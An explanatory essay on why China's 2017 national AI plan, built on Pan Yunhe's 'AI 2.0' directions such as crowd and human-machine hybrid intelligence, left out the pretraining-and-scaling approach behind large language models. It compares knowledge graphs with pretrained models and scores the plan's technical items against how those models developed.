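# Why China's 2017 AI plan did not anticipate large language models

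## The 2017 plan and the rise of large language models

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan) is China's national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). The State Council, the country's cabinet, completed it on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. Its main aim was to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. AI then advanced very fast, but mainly through an approach that the plan's technical agenda left out. Companies trained larger and larger neural networks on more and more text, which produced large language models such as the ones behind ChatGPT. People still disagree about whether the omission makes the plan a failure, a partial success or merely early.

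### The plan

The State Council set goals for three dates, each with target industry sizes. The figures below come from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), an English version by four China specialists.

| By | Standing of Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the advanced level worldwide | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
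| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications all at a world-leading level | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

A trillion yuan was then worth roughly 150 billion US dollars. None of the financial targets depended on a particular method, so China could in principle have met them all with face-recognition cameras, factory robots and driverless cars, without language models.

The technical agenda is more specific. It grew out of "AI 2.0", a name that Pan Yunhe, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, gave to what he saw as a new stage of the field. Pan (2016), in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, proposed five directions for Chinese research, and the State Council took over all five:

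- Big-data intelligence turns large bodies of data into usable knowledge, and that knowledge into decisions.
- Crowd intelligence is problem solving by many people and machines working together over the internet.
- Cross-media intelligence combines text, images, sound and video, so that a machine can recognise and reason about its surroundings from all of them at once.
- Human-machine hybrid intelligence joins people and computers in systems that outperform either alone.
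- Autonomous intelligent systems are machines, such as driverless vehicles, drones and factory equipment, that operate without a person steering them.

DigiChina's translation mostly renders the plan's term for crowd intelligence as "swarm intelligence", which can mislead English readers into thinking of drones. Pan's example for big data was AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. His examples for crowds were Wikipedia and EyeWire, an online game in which 165,000 volunteers from 145 countries helped to map nerve cells in the retina.

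The State Council named the five directions as the areas in which China should make important progress by 2020. It listed them first among its basic theories, ahead of advanced machine learning, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing. It also made them the core of a new central research programme, the AI megaproject, and put the Ministry of Science and Technology in charge of it.

The plan lists natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, eighth of eight key technologies, with an emphasis on grammar, word concepts and the analysis of meaning. The State Council wanted machines that could generate text in several styles and languages. It also called for breakthroughs in unsupervised learning, which means learning from unlabelled data, and for computing engines to support "large-scale training", though it listed the engines under human-machine hybrid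 intelligence. So in July 2017 the plan contained several ingredients of a large language model, but not their combination in one general-purpose network, trained on raw text, that its builders improve mainly by making it bigger.

### How a large language model works

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper in which the American company OpenAI introduced its model GPT-3, gives this example: "Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend". A good model puts most of the probability on "Bob". To do this, it has to use the name in the previous sentence as well as patterns in which words often follow "friend". To write longer text, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

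The probabilities come out of a long calculation full of adjustable numbers, the parameters. Training sets their values. The software feeds in a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the token that really came next, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more probable. Then it does the same with more text, over and over. In symbols, training looks for the parameters $\Theta$ that maximise

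$$\sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \ldots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

where $u_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $k$ is the number of earlier tokens that the model can use. The important practical point is that the text supplies its own answers. Nobody has to label anything, so the supply of training material is close to the supply of writing.

The network that does this calculation is nearly always a transformer. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, presented the design in June 2017, while most of them worked at Google. The leading designs until then were recurrent networks, which process a sentence one token after another, so that each step has to wait for the last. A transformer instead works on all positions of a training passage at once. For every token it computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with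 the keys at the others, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that produces the weights. In the example about Alice, a trained model could give "Bob" a heavy weight when it computes what follows "friend", however far apart the two words are. In a model that predicts the next token, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, since otherwise it could copy the answer. The full network stacks many such layers. The work within a layer runs in parallel, which suits graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training. This is a large part of why engineers could later make transformers so big.

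A well-informed official who read "Attention Is All You Need" in July 2017 would have seen a better translation system and almost nothing that pointed to large language models. The larger model that Vaswani and colleagues built had 213 million parameters and trained for three and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors. It beat the previous best English-to-German results by more than two points on BLEU, a standard score for translation quality. They also found that bigger versions did better and that the design could parse English grammar. For future work, they proposed applying it to images, audio and video, and finding faster ways to generate output.

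Pretraining made it possible to adapt one transformer to many language tasks. In June 2018 Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, trained a transformer to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books. They then adapted the same network to separate tasks, such as answering exam questions or judging whether two sentences mean the same, with a modest amount of labelled data for each. This first GPT set records on 9 of 12 test sets, often against systems designed for that one task. In October Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google, in *BERT*, did something similar with 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. They hid 15 per cent of the tokens and trained the model to predict them from the words on both sides, which makes BERT good at analysing text but poorly suited to writing it. BERT set records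 on eleven tasks.

The first GPT had about 100 million parameters, fewer than the larger translation model of the year before. In 2018 the training material changed, as did the way people used the trained model, and the great increase in size came later. Brown and colleagues trace the growth of transformer language models from that 100 million to 1.5 billion in 2019, 17 billion in early 2020, and then 175 billion in their own GPT-3.

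Scaling up a model means increasing three quantities together: its parameters, the text it trains on, and compute, the number of arithmetic operations that the training takes. The third follows roughly from the other two. Each token requires one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce a prediction, and about twice as much work again to adjust the parameters, so six operations in all. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens:

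$$6 \times 175 \text{ billion} \times 300 \text{ billion} \approx 3.1 \times 10^{23} \text{ operations}$$

A machine doing a million billion operations a second would need about ten years to train the largest GPT-3 model. That is nearly 600 times the computation used for the larger BERT model and about 14,000 times the figure "Attention Is All You Need" gives for its translation model, though the GPT-3 and translation teams counted operations differently.

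Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million parameters up, on the same amount of text, and scores on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size. Instead of retraining the model for each task, they put an instruction or a few worked examples into the text and let the model continue. On a test made of passages with the last word missing, the full GPT-3 scored 76 per cent without examples, against a previous best of 68, and 86 per cent with them. The same examples lowered the smallest version's score by almost 20 points, so the ability to use them came with scale. GPT-3 still did badly on some tests of whether one sentence follows from another. The paper also quotes other researchers who had concluded that year, from the same missing-word test, that adding ever more hardware and data was the wrong way forward.

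OpenAI released ChatGPT, a conversational model, online free of charge on 30 November 2022. The company built it from a later model in the same family, which had finished training early that year (OpenAI, 2022). Human trainers wrote sample conversations and ranked alternative answers, and OpenAI used both to adjust the model. Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, called it an "early demo", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*.

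### The two stories on one timeline

| Date | China's plan | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Pan publishes the AI 2.0 paper | |
| June 2017 | | Vaswani and colleagues publish the transformer, as a translation system |
| July 2017 | The State Council completes the plan (8 July) and releases it (20 July) | |
| June 2018 | | OpenAI's first GPT: pretraining on books, about 100 million parameters |
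| October 2018 | | Google's BERT: up to 340 million parameters |
| May 2020 | First target year | OpenAI's GPT-3: 175 billion parameters |
| November 2022 | | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

The State Council finished the plan within weeks of the transformer paper, about eleven months before anyone published a GPT-style pretrained transformer and more than five years before ChatGPT. Pan had published the five directions even earlier, before the transformer existed. The plan therefore could not have mentioned GPT. But it was meant to hold until 2030, and both GPT and BERT were public by the end of 2018. This leaves open why the agenda of 2016 and 2017 left out training large general models on raw text, and how much that omission mattered once the method was public.

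### Predicting, funding and adopting

Saying that the plan "missed" large language models can mean three different things, and much of the argument about the plan comes from confusing them. Critics who point to crowd intelligence as an embarrassment and defenders who point to the strength of Chinese models today can both be right, because the critics are talking about prediction and the defenders about adoption.

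The plan's scientists failed to predict the method only if they could have seen it coming and did not. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argued in a 2025 history of Chinese AI policy that leaders in 2017 understood AI mainly through particular applications, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and industrial automation, and that the potential of generative models was not yet apparent to policymakers. That is plausible, but it does not show whether the scientists who devised the plan's five directions could have predicted the method. The fair comparison for them is with what specialists could have known from the research published in 2016 and early 2017, and with what their colleagues abroad expected.

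Failing to fund large language models is different from failing to predict them, because a government can guess wrong and still fund the right technology. The State Council left room for this by undertaking to adjust the plan in response to "new trends in technological development". It also wanted companies, rather than ministries, to lead in choosing technical routes for commercial products. If the science ministry had moved money towards pretraining in 2019, the plan's wording would hardly matter now. The evidence on funding is in the ministry's project guidelines, which are its calls for research proposals, and in what government bodies were buying from AI companies.

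A failure to adopt would mean that China lacked the engineers, chips, data or companies to use the method even after others had demonstrated it. In the Carnegie Endowment's account, ChatGPT showed that Chinese AI had fallen behind despite years of heavy investment, yet by early 2025 the DeepSeek-R1 model had put Chinese developers at the global frontier. A gap of a little over two years looks more like a delay than an inability to adopt. The delay may also have had causes other than the plan. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared. Carnegie judges that the controls had only a modest effect, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia, the main supplier, designed new ones that complied with the rules. But nobody in China knew that at the time, so companies had to plan their response to ChatGPT under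 the threat of losing access to advanced chips.

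## How the plan's scientists arrived at crowds and human-machine teams

Pan explained the reasoning behind the five directions in a paper of only five pages. Pan writes that research helps move AI forward, but that changes in the "information environment", and the social goals that come with them, always matter more. The information environment is the stock of data, devices and networks that a society has at a given time, such as phones, sensors, websites and connected cars. On this view, someone who wants to know where AI is going should look at changes in data and public needs before looking at laboratories.

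### Three failures in the history of AI

Pan draws this claim from three setbacks. In 1973 James Lighthill, a British mathematician, reviewed AI for the Science Research Council, which funded research in Britain. According to Pan, Lighthill saw some value in work on automation and on the central nervous system, though the results disappointed him. He saw no value in work on robots and thought it should stop. Pan comments only that AI was in its infancy at the time. He seems to mean that poor early results are weak evidence of what a field will eventually achieve.

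Pan does not apply this lesson consistently. Later in the paper, his reasoning about robots is close to Lighthill's own. He observes that most robots modelled on living things had failed in use, giving the US military's four-legged "mechanical mule" as an example, and concludes that driverless vehicles, drones and factory equipment are the easier and cheaper course for China.

The next setback was Japan's Fifth Generation project, which the Ministry of International Trade and Industry began in 1982 to build a computer that could reason. The computer was designed to run logical inference on 1,000 processors in parallel, store a billion items of information, and listen and speak. By Pan's account, the project had spent $850 million by 1992 without solving its main technical problems. He concludes that innovation and software should lead AI, with hardware in support.

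This is a fair lesson from the Japanese project, but it applies poorly to neural networks. The Fifth Generation machines ran logic programs, which derive conclusions from facts and rules written by people. A faster machine lets such a program search further or finish sooner, but doesn't add to those facts and rules. With a neural network, developers can use the extra computing power to train a bigger model on more text, and the model learns more. The Fifth Generation is therefore good evidence that a government can waste a lot of money on hardware when the software makes poor use of it, but weak evidence about software that uses the hardware well.

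Pan's last example is Cyc, which began in 1984 as an attempt to write down human common sense so that a computer could reason from it. (Pan places the project at Stanford, but its founder, Douglas Lenat, who had taught there, ran it at MCC, a research consortium in Texas.) Staff entered facts by hand, one at a time, such as that people stop buying things once they are dead. Pan dates Cyc's decline to the end of the 1990s, when search engines could draw on the whole internet, and links to outside databases did not reverse it. He concludes that nobody can get knowledge on that scale out of human experts, so machines should acquire it automatically from their environment.

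That is very close to the case for pretraining. A pretrained network learns facts without anyone entering them, and it learns them from the same internet that Pan credits with overtaking Cyc. But Pan still wanted the machine to end up with explicit knowledge, like that in a knowledge graph (a database of entities and the named relations between them).

The lessons of Cyc and the Fifth Generation are also hard to follow together, at least with hindsight. Pretraining is automatic, as Pan asked, but it needs an enormous amount of hardware. A scientist who accepted both lessons would look for a way to gather knowledge automatically without relying on big machines. One obvious way is to use software to collect and combine what internet users already know. Pan does not make this connection, so it is only a guess at why crowds appealed to him.

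Pan concludes from the three cases that AI's failures consistently came from a mismatch with a changing information environment, and his whole argument rests on this premise. Only Cyc clearly fits it. Lighthill was judging a young field, and the Japanese project, by Pan's own account, misjudged the roles of hardware and software.

### From a new environment to new goals

Pan thinks the information environment drives AI, and he says it has changed because cyberspace has become a third "space" alongside the physical world and human society. He uses "cyberspace" to cover sensors all over cities, phones in people's pockets, and networks that link people and record what they want. He infers that AI's data will increasingly come from sensors, networks and mixed media.

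Pan also expected this to weaken the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. The test uses only symbols, and he thought intelligence based on perception would go beyond what it could test. In hindsight this was a serious mistake, since ChatGPT, as OpenAI released it, was roughly a system that only exchanges typed messages.

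Pan uses market figures to show social demand. More than 330 Chinese cities were building "intelligent city" systems, in a market worth over 80 billion yuan. Sales of industrial robots in China had risen by 54 per cent in 2014, to 56,000. The market for voice technology was worth an estimated 4.68 billion yuan in 2015, about a seventeenth of the intelligent-city figure. Search engines, the only big language business on the list, brought in about 60 billion yuan in 2014, but they mostly found pages that people had already written. A planner using these figures would put cities and factories well ahead of machines that converse. But demand for a general-purpose language model could not have been measured in 2016, because nobody had one to sell.

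Pan then argues that the goal of AI has changed. The field's founders wanted to use a computer to simulate human intelligence, while the new aims are systems that combine people and machines, crowds that work through networks, and "more complex" systems, such as intelligent cities, that join people, physical things and cyberspace. This argument has a gap. New data and new customers can change which projects produce results first, but a hospital or a city government would still find a general-purpose machine useful, so giving up on one makes sense only if it is out of reach.

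Pan knew what was going on in the field. He calls deep learning the hottest technology in industry and mentions that Google had bought DNNresearch, the tiny neural network company of the Canadian researcher Geoffrey Hinton. He cites Xiaobing, Microsoft's Chinese chatbot, as a sign that conversation was starting to replace graphical interfaces. He even expects AI 2.0 to include a "computational knowledge engine" that can read human knowledge, recombine it and make suggestions about social problems. This describes one use of today's large language models fairly well, but he does not suggest in the paper that a single network, trained on text, could do all this.

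Pan's premise has held up better than the conclusions he drew from it. Large language models did depend on a new information environment, because OpenAI could not have trained GPT-3 without hundreds of billions of words online. But the internet mattered for training them because people had written so much on it, whereas Pan was mostly interested in it as a way to organise people. He valued Wikipedia as an example of a crowd working together, and its text was later used to train BERT.

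### The 60-year forecast

Pan thinks machines may surpass people in specialised fields, but he says that surpassing them in general intelligence is "unlikely to occur in the next 60 years", that is, before about 2076. He cites no survey or model and does not define general intelligence. He may have chosen 60 years to match the age of the field, which he counts from the Dartmouth meeting of 1956, though he does not say so.

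The forecast matters a great deal to the argument, because it makes human-machine teams look like the better bet. The 2017 plan ran to 2030, 14 years after Pan's paper. Suppose that "unlikely" means a probability of 50 per cent at most over the 60 years, and that the risk is the same in each year. Then the probability that machines surpass people by 2030 is at most

$$1 - 0.5^{14/60} \approx 0.15$$

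If "unlikely" means 25 per cent, the figure drops to between 6 and 7 per cent. These assumptions are illustrative, but any reasonable ones give a low figure. A government that accepts a low figure should expect people to keep doing most of the work that calls for general intelligence until well after 2030, so it makes sense to invest in whatever makes them better at it. Pan's formula for a human-machine team is "1 + 1 > 2", and his examples are wearable devices, driver-assisting vehicles, exoskeletons and surgery by a person and a machine together.

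This reasoning uses the wrong threshold, because a technology can become general-purpose long before it becomes better than people at everything. Pan has one category for specialised systems, which can beat people at a single task, and another for machines that surpass people in general. GPT-3 fits neither, since in 2020 it was far less capable than a person overall, but the same network could translate, answer questions and write passable prose. Even a planner who fully accepted the 60-year estimate therefore had reason to fund general-purpose models, and human-machine teams would have been among the best uses for them.

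### How a crowd gets more capable

Pan borrows a classification of crowd work by difficulty. In the simplest kind, someone splits a job into small tasks and hands them out. Harder kinds link the tasks into complex workflows, and the hardest are "problem-solving ecosystems". His main example is EyeWire, a brain-mapping game. Its players look at microscope images of thinly sliced retinal tissue and colour in the path of one nerve cell from slice to slice. Software proposes which patches belong to the cell, and the players correct it. The results helped scientists study how the retina detects motion.

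The job is well suited to a crowd, but it is enormous. Diana Friedman, writing for the New York Academy of Sciences, reports an estimate that 100 people working non-stop would need 500,000 years to map the neurons in one human brain, or 50 million years of one person's work. If the work divided perfectly, the 165,000 volunteers in Pan's paper, also working non-stop, would need about 300 years. Finishing in ten years would take five million people. The other way to speed up the work is to improve the tracing software so that each person has less to correct.

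A larger crowd also takes more work to manage. *EyeWire Brain Mapping*, a case study on a US government website, reports a community of more than 200,000 players and a team of "game masters" to run it. For the first competitions, staff looked up the leaders in the database by hand and pasted the results into shared documents.

In January 2017 Li Wei and colleagues published *Crowd Intelligence in AI 2.0 Era*, a survey of nearly 30 pages. They present crowd intelligence as a new way of solving problems, already used in traffic monitoring, logistics and services that people order online and receive in person. They single out the research problems of organising a crowd, motivating its members and controlling the quality of their work.

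Quality control shows most clearly how a crowd improves. Suppose $n$ people, an odd number, answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right with probability $p$. The majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each person is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of five is right about 84 per cent of the time and a majority of 25 about 98 per cent. Ordinary people and simple software can produce this large gain, but it disappears if everyone shares the same misconception, and the next question needs another 25 answers. A crowd's work can build up into something lasting, as it does in Wikipedia, but more work still takes more human hours.

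A language model gains ability in a different way. Its builders add parameters, text and compute, pay for the training once, and can then copy the result. A machine that needed ten years to train GPT-3 could do the arithmetic for an answer of 1,000 tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token, in about a third of a second:

$$2 \times 175 \text{ billion} \times 1{,}000 = 3.5 \times 10^{14} \text{ operations}$$

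Real systems are slower than this because they also have to move the parameters in and out of memory. Still, learning takes far more computation than use, whereas a crowd's work doesn't drop in a similar way when it maps another brain. The text also comes from a crowd, since millions of people wrote it, but the developer doesn't have to recruit them, set them tasks or keep them interested.

The AI 2.0 scientists also applied crowds to language. Also in January 2017, Zhou Lekui and colleagues published *Disambiguating Named Entities with Deep Supervised Learning via Crowd Labels*, on how to decide which person, place or thing a name in a text refers to. They had people mark the right match for each name and used those labels to help train a neural network. The approach was sensible and combined people and deep learning much as Pan had proposed, but the supply of labels limited what the network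 could learn from people, a limit that pretraining removed.

### Human-machine teams

Zheng Nanning and colleagues did for hybrid intelligence what Li had done for crowds. Their survey, *Hybrid-Augmented Intelligence* (2017), begins by claiming that however intelligent machines become, they cannot completely replace people, because human life is uncertain and vulnerable and the problems people face are open-ended. This claim is stronger than Pan's forecast, which has an end date. If it is right, building AI around people will always be the correct design.

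They describe two designs. In one, the machine handles the cases it can predict with confidence and passes the rest to a person, whose answers help improve the machine. In the other, researchers build a model of some part of human thinking, such as intuition, memory or causal reasoning, into the learning system. Driverless cars are one of their main applications.

Suppose that, in the first design, a doctor can read 100 scans a day, the machine passes one scan in five to the doctor, and these take no longer than usual. The hospital can then process 500 scans a day. If the machine improves until it passes on only one in fifty, the number rises to 5,000. Nearly all of this growth comes from the better machine, because the doctor's hours are fixed and limit the total. A programme for hybrid intelligence therefore needs another source of steadily better machines, because putting a person in the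 loop does not produce them.

The second design does offer a way to build better machines, but it is also where Zheng and colleagues differ most from the approach that succeeded. Their systems would improve as researchers learned more about how people think and worked out how to put that knowledge into a program. Builders of large language models put in very little knowledge of this kind by hand and let training find whatever helps to predict text.

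The claim that machines can never replace people also confuses who should be responsible for a decision with who can improve it. Where a mistake could kill someone, there are good reasons to want a human to approve the decision, and those reasons may still apply however much AI improves. But they don't show that people will always make the decision better, which must be true for "1 + 1 > 2" to hold. Once the machine is much better than its human partner, the partner's corrections can make the result worse.

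### Who was in the room

The plan does not name its drafters, so one has to infer who shaped it from the people and documents around it. A large study by the Chinese Academy of Engineering, "Strategic Research on Artificial Intelligence 2.0 in China", backed Pan's directions. A book of the study's results, listed by the bookseller Schweitzer Online, covers the five directions along with manufacturing, cities, agriculture, healthcare and education.

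Pan had offered the directions as suggestions for Chinese research. About seven months later, in July 2017, the opening of the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划*, the Chinese text of the plan, stated that they had become the priorities of AI development, without mentioning that this was one group's view. The same passage repeats Pan's premise that AI's progress comes from forces such as the mobile internet, big data, sensor networks and strong economic and social demand, though it adds supercomputing and brain science. Officials who relied on this description of the field would have had little reason to check it against what foreign laboratories were working on.

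Pan had spent much of his career on the things he recommended. *Yunhe Pan*, a profile by the Computer History Museum in the United States, describes him as a pioneer of intelligent computer-aided design and computer art in China who also worked on smart cities, digital libraries and knowledge centres, and came up with the concept of cross-media intelligence. His list of earlier Chinese achievements that AI 2.0 should build on includes innovative design, cross-media computing, knowledge centres, intelligent cities and intelligent libraries. He cites a 2008 paper he co-wrote to support the statement that Chinese scientists had proposed cross-media computing. This isn't improper, since experts usually recommend what they know, but his background explains part of the agenda more simply than the lessons of history do.

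None of the three Chinese scientists had made a career in language processing, and that probably mattered more than their seniority. Pan was born in November 1946, according to Wikipedia's *Pan Yunhe*, and so had just turned 70 when the paper came out. He had been president of Zhejiang University and a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Li Wei, a computer scientist at Beihang University, was born in 1943, and Zheng, who works on computer vision at Xi'an Jiaotong University, in 1952. Hinton, who had spent decades on neural networks, was about the same age, born in 1947.

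The best public record of the wider circle is the member list of the advisory committee that the science ministry announced on 15 November 2017, four months after the plan came out. Murphy's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* lists 27 members. Pan was the head, 16 others belonged to one of China's two national academies of science and engineering, and five represented industry. The members included Li Wei and Zheng, as well as the immunologist Cao Xuetao, the urban planner Wu Zhiqiang and the public policy scholar Xue Lan, a sensible mix for a plan about using AI throughout the economy.

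This committee's industry members did include company researchers who worked on language. One was Wang Haifeng of Baidu, China's largest search company. He is a machine translation specialist and a former president of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main international society for language processing. Another was Hu Yu of iFlytek, a speech recognition company. It is less clear whether such researchers had any influence before July 2017. In *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China*, a 2020 account of the plan co-written by Pan, Wu, Lu and colleagues describe themselves as academic and industry experts who were involved at various stages, a description that does not specify who joined when.

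More language specialists might not have changed much. In mid-2017, language research at a company like Baidu mostly meant translation, search and speech, and even "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, presented it as a better translation system. A stronger criticism is that the full committee appears to have met too rarely afterwards to advise on such a fast-moving field. According to Murphy, Chinese media reported only one other event that the full committee attended, a planning meeting on 15 February 2019, the day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, its model with 1.5 billion parameters. That makes two reported gatherings in fifteen months, though the members may well have met in smaller groups or out of public view.

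## Turning data into explicit knowledge, and what pretraining did instead

Pan had concluded from the Cyc project that machines should gather knowledge automatically. In January 2017, he and three colleagues at Zhejiang University wrote in *Challenges and opportunities* (Zhuang, Wu and colleagues, 2017) that AI 2.0 should "transform big data into structured knowledge" and help society make better decisions. Six months later, the State Council called for the same sequence, from big data to knowledge to decisions.

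"Knowledge" here means information in a form that people can read and software can check, such as the statement that aspirin slows blood clotting. English readers can easily miss this narrow meaning because DigiChina translates the first item in the plan's list of priorities as "cognitive learning". A second English version, the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2023), has "knowledge learning", which is closer to the Chinese (知识学习).

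### From documents to an explained answer

Zhuang and colleagues did not reject neural networks. They cited the 2014 translation paper by Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, which introduced the attention mechanism that the transformer later relied on, and another translation paper whose lead author, Ilya Sutskever, went on to co-write the first GPT paper. But they thought a network that learned only from data would not be enough. They concluded that combining machine learning with human knowledge could make AI "explainable, robust, and general", partly by adding logical rules to models that learn from data.

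A 2016 paper in their reference list, *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules* by Hu, Ma and colleagues, describes one such combination. The network classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers give it the rule that in a sentence of the form "A but B", the part after "but" determines the sentiment of the whole sentence. The network then learns both from the labelled sentences and from its own predictions, corrected to fit the rule. A good rule can replace many labelled examples, but a person has to devise it.

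The larger aim was a knowledge graph that software fills by reading. Suppose someone asks: "My father takes warfarin. Can he take aspirin for a headache?" Warfarin is a drug that slows blood clotting. A system built around a knowledge graph would work roughly like this:

1. It reads drug leaflets and medical articles and picks out the entities, such as warfarin, aspirin and clotting. It also has to recognise that "acetylsalicylic acid" is another name for aspirin.
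2. It extracts the relations between them and stores each as an entry in the graph: warfarin slows clotting, and aspirin slows clotting.
3. It applies a rule to the entries. For any two different drugs $x$ and $y$:

$$\text{slows clotting}(x) \wedge \text{slows clotting}(y) \Rightarrow \text{bleeding risk}(x, y)$$

4. It warns the family, and shows the two entries, the rule and the leaflets that the entries came from.

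This design is attractive because 2,000 entries and one rule are enough to check every pair of 2,000 drugs for this danger. There are 1,999,000 such pairs, far too many for anyone to study one at a time. A pharmacist who disagrees with an answer can also see which entry or rule produced it and fix that entry or rule.

The design works poorly when the graph is incomplete. If the father's headache tablets have a brand name that is not in the graph, the rule cannot be applied to them. Software that treats a missing entry as a "no" will then report no danger, while more careful software will report that the answer is unknown. Gaps are more likely to matter when a question needs several facts. If the graph holds 90 per cent of the relevant facts and a question needs four of them, the chance that all four are there is only about 66 per cent ($0.9^4$), assuming the gaps are independent.

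Rules are brittle too. Doctors prescribe warfarin and aspirin together for some patients with artificial heart valves, so a rule that always forbids the combination is wrong. An exception for heart valves would depend on the dose and the patient's history of bleeding, which need entries and rules of their own. A medical team might be able to maintain these rules for one class of drugs, but maintaining rules for everything people ask about is close to the task Cyc failed at, even if software does the reading.

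### The same question in a pretrained model

A pretrained model has no entry for warfarin. But in the leaflets, textbooks, news stories and forum posts that it trains on, words about bleeding often follow a mention of warfarin and aspirin together, so it can't predict such text well unless its parameters capture that regularity. Given the question about the father, it might write "He should ask his doctor first, because taking both raises the risk of bleeding." (A model straight out of pretraining might carry on with a second question instead, as if the text came from a forum. Training on sample conversations, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT, makes an answer much more likely.)

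The wording of the question matters much less than it does for a graph. The family could write "blood thinner" and "something for his head", and the model could probably still answer, because people have written about drugs in all these ways.

A pretrained model's failures are different and in some ways worse. Training favours likely text, which can be false. If a drug appears in only a handful of documents, a model may have learned how warnings usually sound without learning what this drug does. It can then invent an interaction, with an exact dose, in the same confident wording as a true one. Asking the model for reasons does not show whether the answer is right, because the same process generates the explanation, which may not match the calculation that produced the answer. A pharmacist who spots the error cannot fix it by correcting one line, because GPT-3's information about aspirin,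 for example, is spread over some part of its 175 billion parameters.

A hospital checking prescriptions would have had good reason to prefer the graph, even with its gaps. The case for pretraining is that a single improvement tends to help with many subjects and tasks. A team that extends a drug graph to tax law needs new kinds of relation, new extraction software and new rules, and its work on drugs helps very little. When a developer trains a bigger language model on more text, answers about drugs and tax law tend to improve together, along with translation and summaries.

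The graph approach also had a problem that was hard to see in 2017. To fill the graph from ordinary documents, software has to recognise that "may potentiate the effect of anticoagulants" and "don't take this with blood thinners" express much the same fact. Software that can do this reliably, on any subject, already has most of what it needs to answer the family's question directly. The AI 2.0 scientists treated reading as a step toward structured knowledge, but reading turned out to be the hard part, and a model that could do it well often didn't need the structure.

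### What the plan's technical lists got right

In the plan's technical lists, the State Council called for "data-driven cognitive computing models with natural language understanding at the core" (DigiChina's translation), just after naming unsupervised learning as a hard problem to solve. Although the phrase alone fairly describes a large language model, the sentence goes on to describe a sequence from data to knowledge to decisions, in which the model would supply explicit knowledge for later steps.

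The Chinese text is closer to later developments than DigiChina's English translation. China's State Council wrote 人机对话系统, systems for dialogue between people and machines, which DigiChina translates as "interaction systems". In the passage on language processing, "word-concept symbols" translates 字符概念表征, the representation of the concepts behind characters. Chinese researchers also use the last word, 表征, for the representations a neural network learns. "Common AI data models" is an odd translation of 通用人工智能数学模型, which probably means mathematical models of artificial general intelligence. It could also mean general-purpose mathematical models for AI, but the first reading is favoured because Zhuang and colleagues had named artificial general intelligence as a destination for AI 2.0. They described it modestly, as the capability to learn from experience, so the goal need not conflict with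 Pan's 60-year forecast.

A three-year AI programme from 2016 was more direct than the plan about computing power. Chinese ministries issued it to carry out the State Council's "Internet Plus" policy. It called for new computing clusters to support "ultra-large-scale deep learning" and a huge public store of training data, including documents, speech, images and video. A year later, the plan presented such clusters as equipment for human-machine hybrid intelligence.

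The table below compares the main items with how large language models turned out. A hit is something that became central to how these models work or what they can do. A near miss is the right problem or ingredient with the wrong method or role, and a miss is something the successful approach did not use. These labels apply only to large language models, so a knowledge graph can be a miss here and still be very useful to a search engine.

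| Item in the plan | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised learning | Hit | Pretraining learns from text that nobody has labelled. |
| Generating text in many styles, languages and fields | Hit | GPT-3 did this three years later, though the plan names no method for it. |
| Dialogue between people and machines | Hit | This is how most people first used a large language model. |
| Strong generalisation | Hit | One pretrained model can do many tasks. |
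| Data-driven models with language understanding "at the core" | Near miss | The description fits, but the model was meant to feed a store of explicit knowledge. |
| Representing the concepts behind characters | Near miss | Models do learn a representation of each token, but as part of one network, and the plan lists it as a separate technology. |
| Small-sample learning | Near miss | GPT-3 can pick up a task from a few examples, but only after training on an enormous amount of text. |
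| Computing for large-scale training | Near miss | The equipment was right, but the State Council treated it as a support service and not as a main source of ability. |
| Grammar logic and deep semantic analysis | Miss | Builders of large language models program neither, and the network learns what it needs from text. |
| Knowledge graphs with billions of entities | Miss | A language model can answer questions without one. |
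| High explainability | Miss | The models became powerful while remaining very hard to explain. |

Some of these scores are debatable. "Language understanding at the core" might count as a hit, and explainability is as much a goal as a prediction, so it is a miss only in the sense that progress did not depend on it. The number of hits is also weak evidence of foresight, because a list this long was bound to contain some. The State Council named nine topics under advanced machine learning alone, from distributed learning to privacy protection, and unsupervised learning was the seventh.

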